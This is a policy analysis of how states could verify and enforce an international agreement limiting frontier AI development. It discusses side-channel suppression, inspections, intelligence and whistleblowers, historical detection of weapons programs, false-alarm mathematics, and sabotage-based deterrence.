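Devices that record traffic are useful only if nearly all of it passes through them. A state might try to bypass them by sending data out of a server by radio, sound or the power cables. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) argues that inspectors need only keep such leaks very slow, not stop them all. At 5 kilobits a second, copying out a model with 70 billion weights would take more than three years.

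MIRI proposes metal enclosures, electrical filters, jammers and sensors around groups of eight racks. It estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks, not counting guards and inspectors. These estimates come from three weeks of research, and states would still have to build a prototype and let experts attack it.

Inspectors would also take some equipment apart to look for hidden transmitters. If a share p of the racks contains one, and inspectors always recognize it, their chance of finding at least one in n randomly chosen racks is

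1 − (1 − p)^n.

Opening ten racks gives inspectors a 65 percent chance of finding at least one altered rack if one in ten has been altered, but less than a 10 percent chance if one in 100 has. In the second case, they would have to open about 300 to reach 95 percent. Destroying 300 racks at $4 million each would cost $1.2 billion, so inspectors would have to examine most of them without damaging them.

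These odds may still be enough to deter cheating. *Suppressing Side Channels* and *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* both consider a cheater that wants to appear compliant. Such a cheater loses if inspectors catch it once, unless it can pass off a suspicious component as a fault, whereas in ordinary computer security a single success can be enough for the attacker.

### Six ways to catch the same violation

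Because each of these checks has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using several at once in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six largely independent layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself. Three are technical:

- security features in the chips, which would record what the chips do
- taps on the cables between chips
- sensors that measure power use, so that inspectors can check whether the declared work adds up to the site's total computing

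The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and national intelligence services, all of which depend on people. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to these six. They designed the system for projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, so it might miss a smaller one.

The technical layers are independent partly because they rely on different equipment. A state that tampered with its chips' records would still have to deceive the taps and the power meters. Some security features are already common in AI chips, but Baker and colleagues think insecure chips may need replacing. States could add taps and sensors to many existing data centers, but engineers first have to solve several problems. They cannot yet reliably tell from the traffic between chips whether a site did only the work it declared, or predict accurately enough how much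 power that work should have used.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could probably get around all three technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The other three layers need much less preparation, and whistleblower programs could start almost at once. But their effectiveness is unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

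## What intelligence services would find, and how soon

A data center in an ordinary industrial building may look like any other business in a satellite image. Teague and colleagues expect that its equipment could arrive in ordinary shipments and that nobody would remark on the staff coming and going. But some of the people who build and run it know what it is, and one of them could tell a foreign government.

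Intelligence services recruit such sources, question defectors, intercept communications and break into computers. Whistleblowers come forward on their own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources as a highly feasible way to look for secret AI development, one that states could have in place within a year. Of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five would protect whistleblowers, four would use human intelligence or interviews, and two would track where AI researchers work. It is harder to say how often these methods would succeed, and the best evidence comes from secret weapons programs.

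### How long secret weapons programs lasted

North Korea began building a reactor in 1980, and the United States detected it two years later. According to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), American analysts did not realize until 1984 that it was a larger reactor, better suited to making plutonium. They became convinced only in 1989 that North Korea wanted nuclear weapons. When the United States mobilized other countries in 1992, North Korea had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The detection delay was therefore two, four or nine years, depending on how much a government needs to know before it acts.

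The table separates the first serious suspicion from firm evidence for eight programs. The start dates for the Israeli, Soviet, Iranian and Syrian programs are commonly cited estimates and could be off by a year or so.

| Program | Start | First suspicion | Firm evidence | How foreign governments learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1960 | 1960 | Informants and photographs |
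| Soviet biological weapons, expanded under civilian cover | 1973 | 1979 | 1989 | An anthrax outbreak, then a senior defector |
| Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | 1979 | 1983 | 1983 | Satellite photographs |
| North Korea's plutonium reactor | 1980 | 1982 | 1984 | Satellite photographs |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1981 | 1991 | 1991 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz | 2001 | 2002 | 2002 | An exile group made it public |
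| Syria's Al Kibar reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 2007 | Israeli intelligence |
| Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow | 2006 | 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence services |

The Soviet biological program shows how long suspicion can precede proof. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979 made American officials suspect a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments got a detailed inside account only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the program's institutes, defected to Britain ten years later. The Krasnoyarsk radar, by contrast, was too big to hide once a satellite had photographed it, and the argument was over whether its location and purpose broke the treaty on missile defenses. The Soviet Union conceded the violation in 1989.

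Of the nuclear programs, Iraq's stayed secret longest. Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely unnoticed after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes the failure to detect the program partly to a wrong assumption. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons program and judged that Iraq would depend on a foreign supplier for a large reactor. Analysts who expect a secret AI project to need an enormous data center could make a similar mistake.

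For the Iranian sites, the table uses the dates of public exposure, 2002 for Natanz and 2009 for Fordow, which The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility* also gives. Intelligence services may have known earlier. The table counts from the construction of Natanz, but counting from the 1980s, when the centrifuge program behind it began, would give a longer time to exposure. The program stayed largely secret until 2002, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*.

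### Monthly detection rates

A rough detection rate is the number of programs detected divided by the total time they ran before detection. The eight programs ran for a combined 46 years, or 552 months, before there was firm evidence of them, which gives 8/552, or about 0.0145 detections a month. Counting only the time to first suspicion shortens the total to 34 years and raises the rate to 0.0196 a month.

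| What counts as a finding | Findings per month | Chance within 6 months | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| First serious suspicion | 0.0196 | 11% | 21% |
| Firm evidence | 0.0145 | 8% | 16% |
| Rate needed for a one-third chance in 12 months | 0.034 | 18% | 33% |
| Rate needed for a one-third chance in 6 months | 0.068 | 33% | 56% |

By this measure, at the rate seen in these cases, the chance of firm evidence reaches one third only after 28 months. To deter cheating in the basic example, intelligence services would have to work more than twice as fast if the window is 12 months, and nearly five times as fast if it is six months.

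Eight cases is a small sample, though, and only Natanz came to light within about a year of its start. Even if services found one program in three within a year, a sample of eight would include at most one such case about a fifth of the time. A single rate also hides large differences between the cases. If some kinds of program are easy to find and others nearly impossible, a cheater will choose the second kind.

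### Programs missing from the list

The table omits programs that nobody discovered. There may be many such programs among those using centrifuges, which can enrich uranium in a plain building with almost no outward signs. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that a secret program would be enormously difficult to detect. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, which cites Kemp's work. If the table omits four programs that each stayed hidden for ten years, the true rate would be 0.008 findings a month, and the chance of a finding within 12 months would be 9 percent.

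Other omissions make intelligence services look worse than they are. If a service caught a program early and a government stopped it with a quiet warning, the program may never have become famous. The list would have to be missing about 14 programs, each caught after six months, to bring the rate up to what a 12-month window requires. That seems like a lot of missing successes, though some are bound to be secret.

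Historians have tried to avoid this problem by scoring every intelligence assessment they could find. The researcher Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War, and reported in Good Authority that the American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time. Agencies in continental Europe were wrong about half the time. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80 percent of the testable ones were correct. The assessments were very inaccurate in the late 1950s but improved greatly in the 1960s, as analysts learned from their failures.

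These scores are weak evidence that an agency would detect a secret program, because most countries are not building a bomb. If five countries in 100 had secret programs and an agency reported that none did, 95 percent of its assessments would be correct. The studies also measure whether an estimate was right, not whether it came in time, so an estimate made in year six could count as correct even if a government needed it in year one.

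Among the errors Bollfrass studied, underestimates of a country's nuclear progress have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s, though Iraq in 2003 was a major exception. Koch's *Weapons grade* describes research by the political scientist Alexander Montgomery-Amo that found a decades-old pattern of overestimating nuclear threats. Both findings could be right if analysts overestimate how many countries want a bomb but underestimate how far the determined ones have got. That would be bad for a restraint agreement, because it would lead to both false suspicions and late detection.

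### Tips and inspections together

For most of the programs in the table, no inspectors had the right to visit a suspicious building. The IAEA's basic inspections covered declared nuclear sites, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Since the late 1990s, many states have also let the agency visit other locations. No major failure is known under these stronger rules, but almost nobody is known to have tested them.

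The exception is Iran. The agency asked to sample three suspected sites, at least some of which it had learned about from other governments, and at all three it found uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain. The inspectors knew from intelligence where to look, and the samples gave them evidence they could publish. In MIT News' *Explained*, Kemp says that the most powerful insights about Iran came from traditional intelligence rather than inspections, but that such intelligence can be unreliable in closed societies such as North Korea.

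Bollfrass also found that stricter inspections were associated with better intelligence assessments, even when the inspectors only audited records at open sites. A restraint agreement that let inspectors follow up tips could therefore do better than the historical rates. But a visit to a suspected AI site may be less conclusive. Uranium leaves traces that survive a cleanup, whereas a state with a few days' notice might truck its servers away and leave an empty hall with a large electricity connection.

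Even an agency with these powers can take a long time to clear an innocent state. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states that had accepted both sets of rules had undeclared nuclear activities.

### How an AI project compares

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that secret AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs, because only its chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint, and it needs relatively few chips. Scher cites a study which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a project trying to pass the frontier would eventually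 need more hardware.

Staff are the more promising lead. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have skills relevant to frontier AI, and most of them publish, attend conferences and know each other. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* used open sources to identify institutions and people in the field, and described the work of some 30 organizations. An intelligence service could keep such a list up to date and notice when people dropped off it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

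A careful government would leave its best-known researchers at their declared laboratories and have them advise the secret project part-time, or it would staff the project with younger people whom foreign services had not yet noticed. Either choice would slow the project or make leaks more likely.

Chip purchases could also reveal a secret project, unless the state had set aside the chips it needed before the agreement. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could reveal chip rentals and hiring, and IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI computing. Tracking imports has a mixed record with nuclear programs. Intelligence about the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's smuggling network exposed Libya's program in 2004. Yet Bollfrass found that assessments of programs that relied heavily on imports were typically less accurate,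 and the United States underestimated Pakistan's progress even though American and British intelligence were watching Khan when he began as an importer.

### How many insiders it takes

Suppose each person who knows about a project has the same small chance of exposing it, independently of the others. For a one in three chance of exposure within 12 months, the whole group must produce about 0.4 credible disclosures a year on average. That requires each person to have a one in 2,500 chance of disclosing in a given year if there are 1,000 insiders, or one in 250 if there are 100.

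The Soviet biological program's rate of exposure was far below one in 2,500. The program employed tens of thousands of people at its height and ran for about 16 years before Pasechnik defected. Even if the workforce averaged only 10,000, that is one decisive defection in 160,000 person-years. At the same rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have less than a 1 percent chance of exposure in a year. This is a single case from a state that watched its scientists closely and restricted travel, so it mainly suggests that secret projects in closed societies may be hard to detect this way.

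AI researchers may be more willing to talk. Scher and colleagues point out that people taking part in a secret violation may themselves fear superintelligence. A Soviet microbiologist could believe that the weapons would never be used, but an AI researcher who thinks the project could kill everyone, including their own family, has a stronger reason to stop it. However, governments choose whom they recruit, and they are least likely to invite the people who worry most about the danger.

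AI could also reduce the number of insiders, and Scher notes that AI systems are much harder to detect than human researchers. In a project with 30 human staff, each would need to have a one in 74 chance of disclosing it in a year. Koopmanschap and Barten also expect human sources to weaken as sites shrink, because a smaller facility employs fewer people and leaves fewer traces.

### Twenty-eight ways to verify limits on research

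Scher's paper catalogs 28 measures that could help verify a ban on certain AI research. Twelve, such as resident auditors and AI tools that screen code for forbidden work, apply to declared laboratories. Five check how declared chips are used, and three are meant to stop dangerous models and algorithms from spreading. The other eight target covert projects. The table lists them in Scher's rough order of priority, which is based on likely effectiveness and on drawbacks such as lost privacy.

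| Measure | Precedent |
|---|---|
| Secure channels and rewards for whistleblowers | The US securities regulator pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects, over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known laboratories and researchers | Ordinary spying, intercepts and financial records |
| Intelligence to find unknown projects | Past searches for secret weapons programs |
| Interviews with researchers and officials | Inspectors may interview staff under the Chemical Weapons Convention |
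| International search warrants | The same convention allows short-notice inspections anywhere, a right no state has used |
| Public orders from leaders to refuse such work | In 1973 the CIA's director told staff to report activities outside the agency's charter |
| Lie detection | The CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests, though scientists have not shown that these screen people reliably |
| Sting operations | Police use them against drug dealers and weapons buyers |

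The catalog gives no detection probabilities, and several of these measures would work much better against a rogue company than against a government. Scher informally expects a ban to cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law. But a state running a secret project can exempt the participants from prosecution. It also controls the police who would carry out searches, which is why Scher wants warrants to be international.

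Whistleblower rewards make sense at the top of the list because they are cheap and could start quickly. Scher proposes offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, since a person who exposes a government's secret project can hardly stay in the country. However, Scher and colleagues warn that a state may see the rewards as bribing its citizens to defect. Rewards could therefore make the agreement harder to sign, even though they make disclosure more likely.

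Interviews are limited by a lack of good questions and by the number of honest people who would be wrongly flagged. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says their value depends on whether participants can lie undetected. Suppose inspectors interviewed 5,000 leading researchers, 20 of whom worked on a secret project, using a lie detector that was right 98 percent of the time. It would correctly flag about 20 liars and wrongly flag about 100 honest people. The results would help inspectors decide whom to investigate further but would be far from proof. Mulligan (2026) cites the 98 percent figure, from a laboratory test of an AI system, in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, but expects worse results in the field.

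### What AI does to espionage

Mulligan, a researcher at RAND and former CIA officer, expects AI to make work harder for human spies. An intelligence officer working abroad has to meet sources, or at least leave messages for them, without being seen. Until recently, following a trained officer took several teams and many hours. Cameras and drones linked to facial recognition could do it far more cheaply, and software could search months of recordings for the moment when an officer and a source passed the same spot. China, where a secret project would most concern Washington, already has very extensive camera surveillance.

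False information would also become a bigger problem. A supposed informant could use a language model to invent plausible reports about a laboratory and forge documents to match. A government could generate ten fake phone calls for every real one, so that eavesdroppers couldn't tell which were real. Both tricks lengthen the time between a first report and a finding solid enough to act on, even if the first report arrives as early as before.

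Yet Mulligan concludes that human sources will become more valuable, because a trusted person inside an organization can say which calls were real. Many people in AI also have doubts about their work, which gives recruiters an opening that money alone might not. Mulligan worries that officers without AI training would fail to recognize an important remark, though a government could fix that in a few months.

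Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that states' ability to hide nuclear weapons programs may improve faster than others' ability to detect them. In their simulation, AI rapidly improves the technologies that help a state build weapons in secret, while detection improves only in occasional steps. Uncertainty about whether anyone could detect a program then grows. This result depends heavily on the assumed growth patterns, so it shows only how detection could fall behind.

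The United States may be easier to spy on than China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company Gladstone AI, after interviewing laboratory staff and intelligence officers, believed the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all frontier laboratories. If that is right, China might learn of a secret American project within weeks, while the United States might take years to learn of a Chinese one. An agreement needs enough detection in both directions, so easy detection of American projects would not make up for poor detection of Chinese ones. A secret American project would presumably have much better security than today's companies, which would narrow the difference in detection times.

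### The 70 percent estimate

The forum participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry put the chance that espionage would uncover a secret AI project at over 70 percent. The estimate is a personal judgment, not based on a model or historical cases. It also assumes a world in which the great powers have been frightened enough to destroy their own chip-making machines and would probably bomb any hidden project they found. The participant doubts that either the United States or China would try to cheat in that world. Another participant disagreed, arguing that each country could still gain power by building a stronger AI than the agreement allowed, however much it feared AI in general.

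The estimate has no deadline, and what it implies depends heavily on the period assumed. A 70 percent chance spread evenly over two years means 0.05 findings a month and a 45 percent chance of a finding within the first 12 months. Spread over ten years, about as long as the AI Futures Project imagined such a project running, it means 0.01 findings a month and an 11 percent chance within the first 12 months. At the historical rate for firm evidence, 0.0145 findings a month, the chance reaches 70 percent after about seven years. The participant's confidence is therefore in line with the record of past programs if the project needs most of a decade to succeed, but far above it if the project needs only a year.

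## Whether a finding would be believed and acted on in time

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé published "After Detection—What?" The test-ban negotiators were arguing about how to detect violations, and Iklé thought they were neglecting what would happen next. His central claim was that even a very high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

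Work on AI agreements often has the same gap. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and acknowledge that they do not specify what response should follow or what would make that response a deterrent.

A cheater cares about the chance of being found in time multiplied by the chance that the other government then acts. In the basic example, cheating stops being worthwhile once this combined chance reaches one third. If monitoring has a 50 percent chance of exposing a project in time, the cheater will be deterred only if it expects the other government to act on at least two findings in three.

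### What a caught cheater loses

In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) distinguished military measures that restore the situation that would have existed without an agreement from measures that go further. He doubted that restoration would deter much, because a cheater could think "heads you lose, tails we're even". He also thought that world opinion would add little, since people soon forget violations, and that sanctions would worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones.

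Whether a caught cheater ends up "even" depends on how much it values the agreement. The table uses the basic example, in which compliance is worth 2 and an unanswered breakout is worth 3.

| What happens to a caught cheater | Payoff | Chance of detection and response needed |
|---|---|---|
| It gives up the project and stays in the agreement | 2 | 100% |
| It enters a race it expects to do well in | 1 | 50% |
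| It enters the open race of the basic example | 0 | 33% |
| It enters that race and also suffers sanctions or sabotage | −1 | 25% |

Forgiving a cheater that hands over its chips therefore removes almost all of the deterrent. Iklé wanted injured states to show in advance that they would do more than restore the situation before the violation, even if that meant higher military spending and a more dangerous competition. In AI, that competition would be a faster race, which may also put the punishing state in great danger.

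### Effective verification

In the 1980s American officials considered monitoring adequate only if it left time to respond to a violation. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988) includes a speech by Paul Nitze, President Reagan's arms control adviser, about the INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Nitze said that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond, even if it did not find every hidden missile.

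Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a few missiles. But it could not test them, train crews or maintain bases for them without being noticed, and without those things the missiles would not be a usable force. Only inspections anywhere and at any time offered hope of finding every missile, and the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors that right on its territory.

The same standard would let an AI agreement tolerate some hidden chips, but it would be hard to decide how many are significant, because a secret laboratory can test its models indoors, where other governments can't observe the results. A government would have to judge what the hidden chips could achieve before it could respond, and that judgment depends on the disputed estimates of catch-up time. Two agencies could therefore agree that 50,000 chips were missing but disagree about whether that number was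 significant.

### How often an alarm is right

Real monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival is cheating in a given year. Its monitoring detects cheating in 50 percent of the years when it occurs and wrongly raises an alarm in 5 percent of the years when the rival complies. Over 1,000 such years, it would raise 25 correct alarms in the 50 years of cheating and 47.5 false alarms in the 950 years of compliance. About 34 percent of alarms would therefore be correct.

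Reducing false alarms helps more than catching more cheaters. If monitoring caught every cheater but still flagged 5 percent of compliant cases, an alarm would be right 51 percent of the time. If it still caught only half of cheaters but flagged just 1 percent of compliant cases, an alarm would be right 72 percent of the time.

The government could also wait for a second alarm from an independent source, such as a defector's report after a suspicious satellite image. Two alarms would be right 84 percent of the time. But if each source detects half of all cheating, requiring both would cut the chance of detection from 50 percent to 25 percent. That is below the one-third threshold, so a government that insists on strong proof may stop deterring its rival.

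Other countries may demand even more proof. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to persuade America's allies of its "Yellow Rain" allegations that Soviet forces and their partners had carried out chemical and biological attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration later had similar trouble justifying its bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan. Roberts adds that allies may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to join in a punishment. Many countries also have little at stake. Middle Eastern states showed only limited interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and East Asian states showed only limited interest in Iraq's.

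### Punishing alarms without wasting the agreement

Economists have studied a similar problem in cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm is secretly selling more than agreed, or only that demand is weak. Whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms in the model compete openly for a fixed period and then cooperate again.

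We can try the same approach with the payoffs from the basic example, counted once a year. Each state gets 2 if both comply and 0 in a race, and a state that cheats for a year gets 3. A shared monitoring system raises an alarm in 5 percent of years when both comply and in 50 percent of years when one cheats. Every alarm sets off a race of fixed length. Both states value next year's payoffs at 90 percent of this year's.

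| Length of race after an alarm | Gain from a year of cheating | Expected cost of cheating | Value of the agreement if both comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race | 1 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.8 | 19.1 |
| 2 years | 1 | 1.4 | 18.4 |
| 5 years | 1 | 2.8 | 16.9 |
| Permanent | 1 | 5.6 | 13.8 |

If the states ignore alarms, cheating goes unpunished and both will cheat. A one-year race after an alarm is too short to deter cheating. A permanent race deters it easily, but false alarms then destroy almost a third of the agreement's value. A two-year race also deters cheating, and false alarms then destroy only 8 percent of the value.

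Because the threat of punishment deters both states from cheating, every alarm is false. Both governments could work this out and would be tempted to ignore an alarm, but if they did, each state would again have an incentive to cheat.

The model fits small violations better than breakouts, because firms can end a price war, but two years of racing might produce a superintelligence, and one undetected year of cheating might decide the contest. The model's lesson for an AI agreement is still useful: responses to alarms must penalize a cheater and be reversible. Extra inspections or a temporary cut in permitted computing power might qualify.

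How sure a government must be before it responds depends on how much harm a mistaken response would do. Suppose that ignoring a real breakout does 100 units of harm. If a needless inspection does 1 unit, demanding one is worthwhile when the chance of cheating is above about 1 percent. If a needless attack also does 100 units, because it may start a war, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of cheating is above 50 percent. An alarm that is right 34 percent of the time is more than enough to justify an inspection, but not enough to justify an attack.

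### Explanations and challenge inspections

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives a state five days to answer a request for clarification, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. They chose the shorter period because AI advances quickly, and they think it may need to be shorter still. If the treaty's executive council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, call for sanctions or require the state to give up hardware.

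A demand for an inspection produces information even if the state refuses. Suppose that a cheater would refuse 80 percent of the time and an honest state, worried about its secrets, 20 percent. A refusal would raise the estimated chance that the state is cheating from 34 percent to 68. Agreement would lower it to 12 percent before the inspectors arrived. The gap between the two estimates would be smaller if honest states often refused, as Iraq's obstruction of inspectors suggests they might.

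Inspection rights can also make cheating less rewarding. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a 1989 report, considers both the chance of detection and the value of evasion to the cheater. A secret AI project that must be ready to move its servers at a few days' notice would get less work done.

But inspections do not always settle the matter. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defenses, would have chosen satellites over on-site inspections because inspections could raise ambiguities. An empty hall with a large power connection could be one such ambiguity.

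### How slowly states have responded

The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American research organization, lists possible responses to a violation, ranging from doing nothing to military action. One is accommodation, in which other states adjust to the violation. In 1935, for example, after Germany had openly rejected the Versailles treaty's arms limits, Britain signed a naval agreement that let Germany build a much larger fleet.

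Sanctions have sometimes helped. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea in the 1990s, thought they played an important part in moving its leaders toward the decisions Washington wanted. But governments need time to agree on sanctions, and the target may hold out for years.

The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in July 2014 but did not withdraw until August 2019, five years later. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes an extensive American review in 2017 and a range of military options still under consideration. Several analysts warned that leaving arms control agreements could hurt the United States by removing all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. A government that feared a breakout in AI would probably move faster, because Russia's new missile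 did not threaten to decide the whole contest.

Treaty law can add to the delay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the START treaty on strategic arms let a party withdraw if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, but only with six months' notice. The next table shows the effect of such delays when a project needs 12 months for a breakout and monitoring produces 0.05 findings a month.

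| Response | Total response time | Time left for detection | Chance of a timely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart at once, taking two months | 2 months | 10 months | 39% |
| Argue about the evidence for three months, then restart | 5 months | 7 months | 30% |
| Give six months' notice, then restart | 8 months | 4 months | 18% |
| Rely on sanctions that take ten months to work | 10 months | 2 months | 10% |

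Three months of argument are enough to reduce the chance to below one third. An AI agreement could avoid the notice period by letting a state suspend its obligations as soon as it presents evidence, though this would also make it easier to leave on a pretext.

Cheaper monitoring can make up for some delay in restarting. In Gan's main example, cooperation lasts until month 18.9 if the other state can restart immediately. If restarting takes two months but monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 25.4.

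### When the threat to resume a race is credible

A state that has discovered a secret project may still prefer not to race. Gan's test is whether the state would recover more by restarting than it would lose. In the main example, a race has a 60 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and half of the strategic control is worth 2, so restarting recovers 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The state loses 0.6 by restarting instead of continuing to pause, and it loses another 0.2 in the expected value of survival because the chance of catastrophe rises from 20 to 40 percent. Since 1.2 is more than the total loss of 0.8, the state restarts.

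This result depends on how dangerous the race is and how well the state expects to do in it. With the other values unchanged, restarting is not worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe in a race is above 53 percent, or if the state expects less than a third of the control. A government far behind its rival in computing power might therefore accept a breakout it had discovered in time.

Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. For the first 6.1 months, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so the threat to resume the race is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a cheater. After that, safety research done during the pause has made a race survivable enough for the threat to work. But the time available to catch a cheater meanwhile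 shrinks, and at the usual price of monitoring, cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

In a milder version, where a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart it is credible from the first day. But the lower risk gives the states less to gain from cooperating, so they will pay less for monitoring. The agreement then lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

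In the main example, an agreement is possible at the start of the pause only if the chance of catastrophe in a race is between about 27 and 53 percent. Those limits come from invented payoffs and are not a forecast. Still, the people who most fear superintelligence have the strongest reason to want a pause but the weakest reason to threaten a race, so they need some other response to cheating.

### Sabotage and attack

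Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they propose turning this into a deterrent called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centers. Placing data centers far from cities would reduce deaths from physical attacks. Inspections would help states distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial use.

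The proposal does not require a restraint agreement, but it could help enforce one. A state that stops a secret project does not have to overtake it, so it can respond even if a race would be suicidal or its own chip factories no longer exist. It may also have more time to act. If a cyberattack took two weeks to prepare and restarting its own AI development took two months, a finding in month 11 of a 12-month project would leave enough time for the attack but not for the restart.

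Sabotage requires better information than a restart does. Missing memory chips or a defector's report might convince a government that a secret project exists, but the government cannot bomb a site it has not located. If the project is spread over 50 buildings, destroying ten of them might delay it only slightly. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* also questions whether sabotage could reliably stop a rival's progress.

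Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states cannot observe each other's progress well enough for MAIM. Chips and data centers are poor measures of progress, since a better algorithm may matter more. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with strong results from relatively modest hardware. Progress may also come suddenly, at laboratories spread across many sites. And spying to monitor a rival looks much like spying to steal its work.

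Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and that each side might strike early because it expects the other to. At the alarm rates used above, a state that attacked after every alarm would hit an innocent rival about two times in three.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that agreed escalation steps, regular talks and verification would make mistakes less likely than they are now. In their view, most projections put months to years between AI taking over its own research and superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They add that even vague warnings can deter, since American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear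 response.

This is a good reply if the alternative is an uncontrolled race. It is less convincing as a defense of attacking during an agreement, because a mistaken strike could then destroy cooperation that was working. The estimate of months to years also matters a lot. David Abecassis, another critic they answer, thinks the process could take days or weeks, which would leave no time for milder steps such as protests and covert sabotage.

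Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise an objection that resembles Iklé's. They argue that a state loses about as much by stopping an AI program voluntarily as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead with the program. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its rivals would take this as proof of hostile intentions and escalate further. An agreement strengthens their answer if both states benefit from permitted AI and shared safety work, because a cheater that suffers sabotage may lose those benefits along with its project.

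### Data centers within the rival's reach

Plan A would settle the means of retaliation in advance. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that if the deal broke down, the computing hardware built under it would be destroyed. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's machines. The proposed sites in Mongolia and Canada would serve the same purpose, since the rival could destroy them without bloodshed.

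If the rival could disable declared chips within days or even hours, there would be less reward for seizing them. Both states would then rely on the chips they had stored from before the deal. If those amounted to 200 million H100-equivalents, divided as Forethought reports, the United States would have about 160 million and China 16 million. A hidden Chinese project with 500,000 would add only 3 percent to China's total, so its main advantage would be its head start.

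The arrangement protects the two sides unequally. China would return to a race with a tenth of America's chips, and might well expect less than a third of the control. By Gan's test, it would then have no reason to end the deal if America cheated, and the United States would know this. China could still use its switches as a punishment, but it would have to return to a race it would probably lose.

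In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that Canada and Mongolia have their own interests and would bargain over hosting the data centers. Friedman also doubts that vulnerability leads to stability. In a crisis, each side might rush to disable the other's machines before losing its own, and a false alarm could start this.

### When leaders would rather not know

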